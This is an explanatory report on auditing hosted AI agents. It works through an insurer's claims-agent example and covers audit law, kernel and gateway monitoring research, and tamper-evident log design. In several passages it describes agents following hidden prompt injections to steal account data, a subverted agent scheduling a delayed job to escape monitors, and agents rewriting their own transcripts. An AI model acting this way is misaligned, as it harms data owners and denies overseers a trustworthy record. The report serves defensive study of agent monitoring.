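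The high-risk rules probably won't apply to the claims agent. For insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health cover, which doesn't include handling a burst-pipe claim under a household policy. If the insurer later used the same agent to help set health premiums, that use would be high-risk.

Even then, the duty would cover only some of the records an investigator needs. The insurer would have to keep the agent's own log and exported traces for six months, because it controls them, and on Google's service that would mean extending the 30-day default. The duty would not cover the provider's records of its hypervisor, control plane and staff, because the insurer does not control them and the AI system does not generate them.

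The Act defines a "provider" as the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act covers providers wherever they are established. An insurer that builds its own agent could be both provider and deployer, while the cloud company that hosts the agent could be neither. Article 19 gives providers a similar duty to keep logs, again limited to logs under their control. Neither article requires anyone to keep a log that only the host can read.

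Article 25(4) may help a little. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this article finable. Whether plain hosting counts as such a service is debatable.

### Audit rights for financial companies

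The insurer has stronger rights as a financial company than as a user of AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, most insurers and other financial firms. Its Article 30 sets terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. Every such contract must state where the supplier processes data, guarantee the return of that data and require the supplier to help when an incident occurs.

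If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also give the financial firm, anyone it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". Claims handling could plausibly qualify, but the insurer has to make that classification. The supplier must cooperate with on-site inspections and take part in certain penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in.

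The same article lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights, as it often would on a host that many customers share. A provider could respond to a request to examine a hypervisor by offering its SOC 2 report, and the insurer would again be relying on the auditor's sample of 25.

Few insurers could usefully inspect a large cloud company alone. The European Commission's detailed rules under DORA allow pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier send a joint team and share the cost. The team can afford specialists in hypervisors and has more bargaining power over what the audit covers. Firms may also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, but for critical or important functions they may not rely on those alone over time.

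DORA also lets regulators supervise some technology suppliers directly. The European financial authorities designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, and one authority becomes the lead overseer for each. The overseer can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic was not on it, so an insurer using Claude Managed Agents could not rely on DORA's overseers to supervise its host.

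The overseer works to keep the financial system stable and does not take up a single customer's query about a session. The national supervisor tells the insurer about risks the overseer has identified, but the insurer has no general right to read the overseer's file.

None of these rights creates a record, so if AWS kept no record of which physical machine ran the burst-pipe session, an inspector with unrestricted access in June could not identify the machine.

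### Who is supposed to make agents auditable

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Their report on managing the risks of agents is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities.

They divide the work between agent developers and deployers. Developers build the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and traces of reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They also build interfaces that let users inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs, make tampering evident, and monitor the results. Where several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating layer must keep the audit trails coherent.

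The report lists no auditability duties for cloud platforms, even though it elsewhere requires them to provide isolated environments under least privilege and trusted runtimes that bind an agent's credentials to a traceable identity. For the claims agent, the insurer is both developer and deployer, so it has every auditability duty the report lists. It can meet these duties for the log its harness writes and for copies it exports, but it cannot make the host's logs tamper-evident, a task the report assigns to nobody.

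American guidance on agents is at an earlier stage. Bengio and colleagues report that NIST and its AI centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and NIST plans further publications on security controls for AI systems that will cover threats among multiple agents separately. NIST has already issued incident guidance with NSA and CISA, but like the Consensus, it is advice, and a deployer cannot use it to compel a provider to hand anything over.

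### How much an independent auditor adds

One reason to rely on auditors is that they can examine hypervisor settings, staff permissions and incident files that the provider would not show to an ordinary customer. One audit also serves thousands of customers, and letting each of them send its own inspectors would be a security risk. An auditor who compares records from different departments makes it harder for one dishonest employee to hide something.

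A provider pays for its own SOC 2 report, writes the description of its system and decides which services to include. Certified providers have also had serious failures. The payment creates a conflict of interest, but a bigger problem is that even an auditor without one would mostly be reading the provider's own records, which an intruder may control. An audit is therefore reasonable evidence that a provider runs its routines with care, but it does little to show that nobody has subverted the provider.

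The table applies this to the five assumptions. The AI Act column holds only for systems that the logging duty will cover.

| What has gone wrong | SOC 2 Type II | AI Controls Matrix audit | AI Act log duty | DORA audits and supervision | Singapore Consensus and NIST advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the provider is honest and competent | Good support for that belief, for the period tested | The same, with questions about AI | Keeps the deployer's logs for later disputes | Confirms what the provider reports | A sound checklist for the deployer |
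| The provider makes mistakes | Finds frequent lapses, misses rare ones | Comparing inventories may reveal forgotten systems | Keeps records to compare | Strong; inspectors can follow one failure to its cause | Better logs make errors easier to notice |
| Another tenant is hostile | May show that the provider has controls for separation | Shows whether the provider tests separation, and how | Little; the attack may leave no trace in the agent's log | A joint penetration test could find the weakness | Little on auditing the host |
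| The provider's staff or systems are compromised | Weak; may reveal lax access rules | Weak, for the same reason | Helps only if the deployer holds its own copies | The best of these, but still depends on surviving records | Supports tamper-evident copies outside the provider |
| The agent is subverted | Almost nothing | The customer's side checks for monitoring of prompt injection | Useful; the log may hold the planted instruction | Little; the host worked properly | Useful; full tool calls show what the agent did |

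The insurer can improve on some of these entries through its contract. An audit right is more useful if the provider has also agreed to record which host ran each session and which administrators logged in to that host, to keep those records for a stated time, and to preserve them when the insurer reports a problem. A large provider may refuse these terms to a single customer, but a group of insurers preparing a pooled audit would have a better chance of getting them.

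## Experiments on recording what an agent does

Even an auditor with full legal access can read only what somebody recorded. Software can record an agent's behaviour inside the agent's own program, in the operating system beneath it, or at a gateway that its tool and network calls pass through. In the table below, the kernel is the core part of the operating system that gives programs access to files, networks and each other.

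| Recording point | Who must control what | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | Whoever writes or configures the harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls with their inputs and results | Anything the code does not report, such as what a script does once the agent has started it |
| Operating system | An administrator with rights over the kernel | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The reason for those events; work done on other machines |
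| Gateway | Whoever runs the gateway and can close every other route | Each request that passes through, and the reply | Calls that take another route; anything that stays inside the machine |

### Recording inside the agent's code

This method is the easiest to set up, but also the easiest for a subverted agent to interfere with. The OpenTelemetry spans on AWS and Google are an example. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents that keep their transcripts in files their own tools can modify. Two of them rewrote their transcripts when run in a mode that bypasses permission checks. All three accepted a forged entry as a user's message when they resumed a session.

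Records of an agent's actions can be incomplete even when the agent is honest. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a task in which a script wrote and renamed a temporary file, which a separate program on the same machine later read. Langfuse, a tool that traces applications built on language models, recorded the agent's prompts and model calls but none of these file operations. Agent-Warden, the researchers' kernel monitor, recorded the file operations and linked the program that read the file to the agent, but did not record the prompt. Langfuse could have linked these steps only if a developer had added tracing to every program involved.

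The kernel monitor reproduced the chain in all 30 runs of each set-up. But the researchers had scripted the chain and knew what to look for, so the result shows that the monitor works consistently, not what share of an unpredictable agent's actions it would capture. The monitor does not follow network connections, and it misses files that a program maps directly into its memory.

### Joining system calls to their purpose

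A program makes a system call whenever it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file. A log of the claims agent's system calls might show that it opened a file and then connected to an outside address. The calls would look much the same whether the agent was forwarding a plumber's invoice or leaking a policyholder's details.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a monitor that joins these calls to the agent's conversation with its model. It relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) rates eBPF as the only capture method that fully meets its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety, although its robustness depends on which parts of the kernel the monitor attaches to. AgentSight works in four steps:

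1. One eBPF program attaches to the encryption library's functions for sending and receiving, where prompts and replies are still readable text.
2. Another records the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make, and keeps only events from the agent and its descendants (the programs it started, the programs those started, and so on).
3. AgentSight links a model's reply to later events by descent, by timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and by matching text, such as a filename that appears in both the reply and a system call.
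4. A second language model reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a coding agent followed a project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the run a likely attack because the actions did not fit the task. In the other two cases, AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and showed that six coding agents were delaying each other by locking shared files.

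AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%. The cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many actions it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

Some attacks would probably defeat its matching. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subverted agent that adds a job to the machine's scheduler and exits. An hour later the scheduler runs the job, which does not descend from the agent and falls far outside the half-second window. The paper's own monitor labels every file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. It traced this attack back to the model exchange that caused it, and did the same for an instruction that one session planted in a file for another session to read.

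AgentLoupe slowed tasks by up to 8%, while AgentSight slowed them by 1.7% to 4.5% on the same machine. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread too far or get lost. They argue that AgentSight would fail on these attacks because of its design, but leave a direct comparison to future work. The labels exist on only one machine, so a false note that the claims agent saved in AWS's separate memory service would probably lose its label.

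### How much each record helps to detect an attack

The largest comparison is *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AWS and the University of Georgia. They recorded 4,047 sessions of a coding agent, each in its own container. They kept the agent's transcript, the list of available tools and the system calls, which averaged about 3,500 events per session. They then tested how well ten detectors could tell attacks from ordinary work using the transcript and tool list, the system calls, or both.

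A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores below are averages over the ten detectors.

| Attack | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool reads credentials and hides them in a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A tool or agent reads credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
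| Planted text misleads the agent through documents it retrieves | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Planted text steers the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The hidden theft never appears in the transcript. The misleading document changes what the agent writes but leaves hardly any trace in the system calls, so system calls alone would be a poor choice for an insurer worried about planted text in claim attachments. Switching on an ordinary server monitor would not be enough either, since the default rules of Falco, a standard monitor for Linux, scored 0.57 on the same sessions.

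### Recording at a gateway

A gateway can record tool calls that the agent's own code does not log, though someone has to build that record. This works only if the calls have no other way to reach the tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes that it has no audit trail by default.

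The record also needs an identifier that links the agent's actions to business records. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in finance, describes an institution that logged its agents' tool calls but could not match them to customers' cases. It then required every call to include a case number, which meant changing any tool that did not accept one. Afterwards, its internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. The insurer could do the same with claim numbers.

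A gateway that loses records when its database crashes is of little use in a dispute. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a gateway that decides whether each tool call may run and saves the decision before it answers, or returns an error if it cannot save. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected the gateway's components in 13 ways, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and compared the answers that clients received with the saved records. Every decision a client received had exactly one record. Shaw then let the database confirm each save before the data had reached the disk. With this change, crashes erased the records of seven decisions in five runs, and the check for tampering still passed.

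A saved decision does not prove that the call ran. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions, or 3.6%, reached the client after its two-second limit, and another 287 requests produced a record but no answer. A client set to refuse calls without a timely decision would not have run any of these calls. An auditor who found "allow" beside the insurer's letter would still have to check that the letter went out. By default, however, the product's client runs the call if the service does not answer, and notes that it ran without a decision.

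Shaw assumes that every call reaches the service. In the tests, a library inside the agent's program sent the calls there, but an agent could bypass such a library by writing its own script. To prevent this, the deployer has to block the other routes on the network or keep the tools' credentials at the gateway.

### "Auditable Agents"

None of these experiments establishes what a record must contain before an auditor can rely on it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict an auditor has to reach, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and derive one requirement from each element:

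- *Action recoverability* (s, the action): the record includes every relevant action, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- *Lifecycle coverage* (c, the context): it includes retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers.
- *Policy checkability* (ν, comply or violate): it contains the fields on which the rules depend.
- *Responsibility attribution* (r, who was responsible): it traces an action back from the tool to whoever began the task.
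- *Evidence integrity* (σ, protection of the record): it guards against later changes, on a scale that runs from no protection to digital signatures.

Each requirement has two measures. For action recoverability, the action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the record keeps for those actions. Suppose the burst-pipe claim involves a policy lookup, a memory write, a claims handler's approval and a letter, and the log omits only the approval. The coverage rate is 3/4. If reconstructing an action takes four fields (tool, input, result and time) and the log keeps only the tool and the time, fidelity is 1/2.

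An auditor cannot tell from that log whether the letter had prior approval or whether the agent looked up the right policy. Nian and colleagues prove that if no relevant record contains a field that a rule requires, the rule stays undecidable however many events the log holds. An insurer should therefore write its rules first and derive the log's fields from them.

*Auditable Agents* presents three kinds of evidence. The first, on existing systems, is indirect because it concerns security flaws rather than missing log entries. *Auditable Agents* argues that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. A scan of the code of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The total may be inflated. Only 134 findings fell in the scanner's highest confidence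 tier, and when a later version of the scanner checked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 raw findings as probable false alarms.

The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Excluding the time a reviewer takes, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A burst-pipe request with two tool calls would take about 17 milliseconds longer, which nobody would notice after waiting several seconds for the model. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

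The remaining experiment covers the case where the logs are gone and an auditor has only a text written by several agents. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent slightly biased its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who held all the keys could then work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, compared with 74% to 84% for two older watermarking schemes.

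In a harder version, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked which agent had caused the failure. The hidden signal raised accuracy from 0–4% to 22–24%. With the names left in, accuracy was only 33–54%. The method recovers which agent wrote a text and part of the order in which agents contributed, but it could not recover an unlogged policy lookup. It also needs honest agents that were prepared in advance, and it needs control over the model's word selection, which customers of a hosted model seldom have.

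Nian and colleagues also answer several objections, including that observability tools, which already show operators what an agent is doing, are enough. They reply that a dashboard of prompts and tool names may omit approvals, the type of data involved and the caller's identity, and may not protect its records from alteration. That is a fair criticism of many products, but a better observability tool could supply the missing fields and safeguards.

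Another objection is that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them afterwards. They answer that a blocked call still needs an explanation, an allowed call needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of where it came from. Aegis is a good example, since the same check that blocks a call also records it. A further objection is that better-aligned models will make auditing less important. They reply that many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals.

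The researchers built all three tools that produced this evidence, and they acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system or examined a commercial one. For now, their framework is more useful as a list of questions. They condense it into an "Auditability Card", which contains questions about each of the five requirements and about what happens when logs go missing. The insurer could put these questions to a provider before signing a contract.

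### Which recording points the insurer could use

*A fully managed platform.* On AgentCore, the insurer writes the agent's code, so it can add recording to that code. On Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the harness, and the insurer depends on the events Anthropic makes available. AgentSight needs rights over the kernel, which AWS is responsible for on AgentCore. The insurer cannot monitor the host, but it could test whether the platform permits a simpler tracer inside the session, like the one King and colleagues used.

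For the rest, it relies on the provider's logs, which can have gaps that customers do not know about. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* disclosed in 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could return a file's contents without recording the access in the audit log. Microsoft corrected the flaw in its own service that August without notifying customers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. Soon afterwards, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents had failed to log certain changes to agents' sharing and authentication settings for about four weeks.

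On a rented virtual machine, the insurer controls the kernel and can run AgentSight or a similar monitor. The agent's account should not have administrator rights, because an agent that controlled the kernel could switch the monitor off. The monitor should also send its records to another machine immediately. The insurer also has to patch the system and keep sessions separate, which a managed platform would have done. The provider still controls the hypervisor and could copy or alter the virtual machine's memory without making any system calls inside it.

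With either arrangement, the insurer can run a gateway on its own premises, as long as the platform lets the insurer restrict the agent's network traffic. The gateway holds the credentials for the policy database, so the agent can't query the database directly. For the burst-pipe claim, the gateway would record the policy number, the record returned and the outgoing letter, and the insurer could use the database's log to confirm that the lookup happened. The gateway could also record memory writes if the agent reached the memory service through it.

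Of the three methods, only the gateway produces a record that a compromised provider cannot edit. An intruder in the microVM could still send false requests through the gateway, or copy a policy record after the gateway had delivered it. For most insurers, it probably makes sense to build the gateway first, then add recording in the agent's code to explain why the agent made each call, and to consider kernel monitoring only if they already run their own virtual machines.

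### Why laboratory figures may not carry over

Most of these tests used coding agents on machines that the researchers controlled. The kernel monitors all rely on an intact kernel, but an insurer that suspected its provider would doubt that the kernel was intact. Cui and colleagues chose physical machines to keep virtualisation from disturbing their measurements. Hosted agents almost always run on virtual machines, so the slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5% that they measured may not hold there.

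Detectors can also learn habits specific to one agent. TabPFN, one of ten detectors King and colleagues tested, scored 0.87 on types of attack it had not seen. When they changed the agent and its harness, the score fell to 0.66. They traced the drop to a count of files in the machine's temporary folder, because the original agent always put files there and the new one often did not. An ordinary software update could have the same effect.

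Researchers who label attacks using captured records can miss attacks that none of the records show. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the captured evidence showed the attack's expected effect. If an attack appeared in neither the transcript nor the system calls, they would have counted the session as harmless, so their scores can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

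The insurer could measure how completely its own deployment records lookups by having a test agent make 200 policy lookups, some through the normal tool and some through a script, and counting how many appear in each record. Even if all 200 appeared, the true rate of missed lookups could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That estimate assumes that later lookups resemble the test ones, but an attacker would look for a route that the insurer had not tried.

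## What a tamper-evident log can and cannot prove

Even if the insurer's records captured every policy lookup, whoever stores them could change them before an auditor arrives. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log detect such a change, but does not prevent it.

### Hashes and hash chains

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same message always produces the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two messages that produce the same one. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is one policy number or a year of logs. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an essay on log design, warns that hash functions do not stay secure forever. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical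 way to produce two messages with the same hash.

A hash chain extends the idea to a log that keeps growing. Each fingerprint covers the newest record and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. Since h₄ depends on h₃, h₃ on h₂ and so on, h₄ depends on every record in the log.

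The burst-pipe claim might leave the four records below. The fingerprints are invented and only four characters long. The last column shows the fingerprints after someone changes record 2 to read "kitchen and bathroom".

| i | Record rᵢ | Original hᵢ | hᵢ after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy lookup, policy 4471 | 9a3f | 9a3f |
| 2 | Memory write, "water damage in kitchen" | c07b | 51de |
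| 3 | Claims handler approves €1,800 | 2e84 | b6f0 |
| 4 | Letter sent, €1,800 | f91d | 073a |

If the forger edits only the record, the auditor computes 51de, finds c07b in the log and knows something is wrong. A more careful forger also recomputes h₂, h₃ and h₄, which takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret key. The forged log then passes every internal check, and the auditor can catch it only if they know from another source that h₄ used to be f91d. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's audit log away from the agent's machine, has the same limit. Its chain exposes single edits and deletions, but a privileged user could rewrite the whole table undetected unless the operator had saved the latest hash in an outside store.

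A saved fingerprint protects only the records it covers. If the insurer had saved h₂ and nothing later, the provider could rewrite the approval and the letter without failing any check. If the provider digitally signs each fingerprint, it cannot later deny having issued it, but it can still sign fingerprints for two different versions of the log.

Deleting a record would break the chain, so an operator needs another way to respect a policyholder's right to have data erased. *aiAuthZ* hashes a fingerprint of each record's contents and stores the contents separately, in encrypted form. The operator can wipe the old contents and the chain still verifies. The wipe becomes a new record in the chain, so an auditor can see that it happened.

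### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking one old record against a chain's latest fingerprint requires data about every record in between. For a log of 80 million events, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) puts the average at 40 million hashes per check, or about 800 megabytes. The paper replaces the chain with a version of the Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979.

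To build the tree, the log's operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until a single root remains. For the four records above:

- a₁ = H(r₁), and likewise a₂, a₃ and a₄
- b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂) and b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄)
- T₄ = H(b₁ ‖ b₂), the root

An *inclusion proof* shows that a record belongs to the log with a given root. To prove that the log contains the claims handler's approval, r₃, the provider sends r₃, a₄ and b₁. The auditor hashes r₃ to get a₃, combines it with a₄ to get b₂, combines b₁ with b₂, and compares the result with the saved root. The auditor never sees the other three records, which could concern other policyholders.

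Each level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold, so 20 levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records. A proof for one record among a million therefore needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3,100 bytes for one event among 80 million, partly because its proofs also include the path to the newest event. On one processor core, it logged 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

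A *consistency proof* shows that the provider has only added records to a log. Suppose the provider adds two records, r₅ and r₆. The new root is T₆ = H(T₄ ‖ b₃), where b₃ = H(a₅ ‖ a₆). The provider sends b₃, and an auditor who kept T₄ can compute T₆ and check it against the provider's new published root. If the provider had altered the approval, it could not find a b₃ that made the two roots match. Other log sizes take more hashes, but the proof stays under two kilobytes even for a million records.

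These trees can also support searches. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each branch can carry a summary of the records beneath it, such as the highest payment offered. An auditor could ask for every letter that offered more than €10,000. The provider would return the matches and a summary of each branch it left out, so the auditor could check that none of those branches contained an offer above that amount. This would prove that the provider had returned every matching letter in the log, but not that the log included everything the agent did.

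Merkle logs already work at a large scale. Certificate Transparency uses them to keep public records of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, and Chrome refuses some certificates unless a known log contains them. *Right to History* (2026) uses the same structure to record the actions an agent takes through its operating system.

A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit a particular fingerprint can tamper freely with the records it covers. They therefore require the log's users to pass each fingerprint on to auditors immediately, and they assume at least one auditor is honest.

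### What a valid proof leaves open

A hash chain can't reveal a lookup that the agent's harness never recorded, because the chain's signatures and fingerprints still verify. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The outside log did better because a different party wrote it, and stronger cryptography inside the harness would not have fixed the problem.

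A chain also preserves false records just as it preserves true ones. Crosby and Wallach's design assumes that whoever submits an event behaves correctly at that moment, and guarantees only that nobody can hide or change the event undetected afterwards. If an intruder writes "claims handler approved €1,800" at 14:40, the chain can later prove that the record existed and has not changed since, but not that a claims handler was involved.

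The end of a log needs separate protection. If someone removes the last record, r₄, the remaining three still form a valid chain. A crash can have the same effect, as it did in Shaw's tests. A copy of h₄ held elsewhere would reveal the loss. Requiring the system to write a numbered record every minute, even when nothing happens, would also reveal it, because the auditor would notice when the numbers stopped.

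*Rollback* means replacing current data with an older version that was once genuine. Suppose that on Monday the agent's long-term memory wrongly says the bathroom flooded, and on Tuesday the insurer corrects it. On Wednesday, the provider restores Monday's backup, by mistake or on purpose. Every hash and signature in that backup is valid, but the agent is again using the false entry. Detecting the rollback requires a record that a newer version existed. An agent that starts each session in a fresh microVM has no such record, so the insurer's own app should keep the memory store's latest fingerprint and check the store against it before each session.

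### Showing different histories to different readers

A dishonest provider can also keep two valid logs and show them to different people, which is called equivocation. Suppose that, after the four records above, the claims handler adds r₅, "stop the payment". The provider hides r₅ from the agent, which then adds its own fifth record, r₅′, "payment released". The handler sees a chain ending in r₅, and the agent sees one ending in r₅′. Both chains are valid, so neither reader can detect the deception by checking only the chain it was shown.

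Mazières and Shasha introduced fork consistency in 2002 (Cachin, shelat and Shraer, *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*). Under fork consistency, a server that hides even one change from a reader must keep that reader's history separate from then on. Li, Krohn and colleagues built a file system with this property in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004).

In the simplest version of SUNDR, each user signs every new operation together with the complete history before it. Before adding an operation, the user's software checks that the history contains that user's own previous operation. The agent's signature therefore covers r₁ to r₄ and r₅′, while the handler's covers r₁ to r₄ and r₅. If the provider later shows the handler a new operation by the agent, its signature will cover r₅′, which the handler's history lacks, so the handler's software will raise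 an alarm. The working system signs compact summaries because downloading the complete history each time would be too slow.

Li and colleagues explain why no system can do better without a trusted party online. The handler may write r₅ and disconnect before the agent connects. Unless the agent has another way to learn that the handler was there, it cannot tell a store that is hiding r₅ from one that never received it.

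The two sides can detect the fork by comparing fingerprints directly, over a connection the provider does not control. They can also use an outside witness. Li and colleagues suggest a "time stamp box", a small trusted machine that updates one file in the store every five seconds. Two readers who both see its latest update know that they shared the same history when it was written, at most five seconds ago. The insurer could run one in its own office, and set both the agent's session and the handler's app to stop when the latest update is too old.

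Several customers who share one log would have to compare fingerprints. A gossip protocol automates this comparison. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) found that most proposed transparency systems depended on gossip, but that the few existing protocols were not suited to near-term deployment. An insurer would probably do better to send its fingerprints to one fixed witness, such as its external auditor.

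A provider equivocates when it shows different clients conflicting versions of its log. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, it must then keep showing its victim the false version forever, and a single comparison of the two versions exposes it. If the provider signed both, its only remaining excuse is that someone else had taken over its systems. That excuse might be true, because the signatures prove that someone used the provider's key to sign both versions, but not who did it.

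### Replaying the machine

Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, used a log to check whether a distant machine had run the right software. Their design comes close to the AUDIT function that Haeberlen had proposed a year earlier. For the claims agent, it would work like this:

1. The insurer and the provider agree on an exact image of the virtual machine, and the insurer keeps a copy.
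2. The provider runs the image under a monitor that keeps a hash chain of every message in and out. The monitor also logs anything else that could change the outcome, such as the exact point in the program at which an interrupt arrived.
3. Each outgoing message carries a signed fingerprint of the log so far, which the insurer saves.
4. At audit time, the insurer obtains the log, checks it against the saved fingerprints, and runs its own copy of the image with the recorded inputs.
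5. If the copy sends a different message from the one in the log, the provider's machine did not run the agreed software correctly. The insurer can give the log and fingerprints to an outsider, who can repeat the test.

The insurer does not need to trust the monitor. If an administrator altered the agent so that it wrote €18,000 in the letter, no correct run of the agreed image could produce that letter from the same inputs, so the replay would fail whatever the monitor had logged. If the provider refused to hand over the log, the saved fingerprints would still prove that the entries had existed.

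Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on cheating in Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that replay would expose all of them. They then ran four of the cheats, and replay detected all four. Recording lowered the game's frame rate by 13% and added about five milliseconds to a network round trip. The compressed log grew by 148 megabytes an hour. Replaying a 37-minute recording, which held about 33 minutes of actual play, took 33 minutes, because the replay skips periods when the processor was idle. An agent that mostly waits for a model should therefore replay much faster than it ran.

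The design depends heavily on the provider, which has to install the monitor, give each machine a certified signing key, and hand over logs and snapshots. The prototype could use only one processor core, because replaying several cores in exactly the same order is much harder. Haeberlen and colleagues also foresaw that cloud customers might lack the computing power to replay everything. They proposed replaying only some segments, but a fault in a skipped segment can corrupt everything after it without detection. They left a full evaluation for clouds to later work.

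An auditor can replay the claims agent's harness without running the model again, which might produce different text. The model's replies arrive over the network, so the auditor can feed in the recorded ones. But the provider could invent a reply and log it as an input. The model service would have to sign every reply to rule that out.

If an administrator copies the policy records from the machine's memory, the replay still matches, because copying changes none of the machine's messages. The replay also matches if planted text in a claim attachment misled the agent, because the agreed software would respond to the same text in the same way. But the auditor then has the planted text and can repeat the run with analysis tools too slow for a live system, for example to trace which input led to the letter.

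### CloudTrail's signed digests

AWS customers can already get a tamper-evident log from CloudTrail, which records calls to AWS's interfaces. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that AWS hashes every log file it delivers to the customer's storage. Each hour, AWS also delivers a signed digest file that lists that hour's log files and their hashes. The signed text includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain.

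This protects well against tampering by the insurer's own staff or by an intruder in the insurer's account. If someone deletes a log file, the digest still lists it. If they delete the digest too, the next digest still refers to the missing one. AWS delivers a digest even for an hour without activity, so an auditor can tell whether an hour had no activity or had its logs deleted.

An auditor still has a few things to look out for:

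- The feature is on by default for new logs that a customer sets up in the web console, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. But AWS only delivers the digests, and the customer has to run the check.
- AWS's checking tool examines only the log files that a digest lists. A forged extra file placed beside the real ones would not make the check fail.
- If someone turns validation off and on again, a new chain begins with no link to the old one, and no digest covers the gap. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives an example in which eight days go uncovered. The insurer should ask for an explanation whenever a new chain begins.
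- A fault can look like tampering. After a disruption, AWS may deliver digests out of order, and the chain can appear broken until the rest arrive.

CloudTrail gives much weaker protection against AWS itself, or an intruder in its logging systems. AWS writes the log, computes the hashes, signs the digests and supplies the public keys for checking them. AWS says that validation detects changes made after delivery, so it would not detect that someone had removed an event before then. Even a log with a valid chain would not record what the agent did in its memory store unless the insurer had enabled data events.

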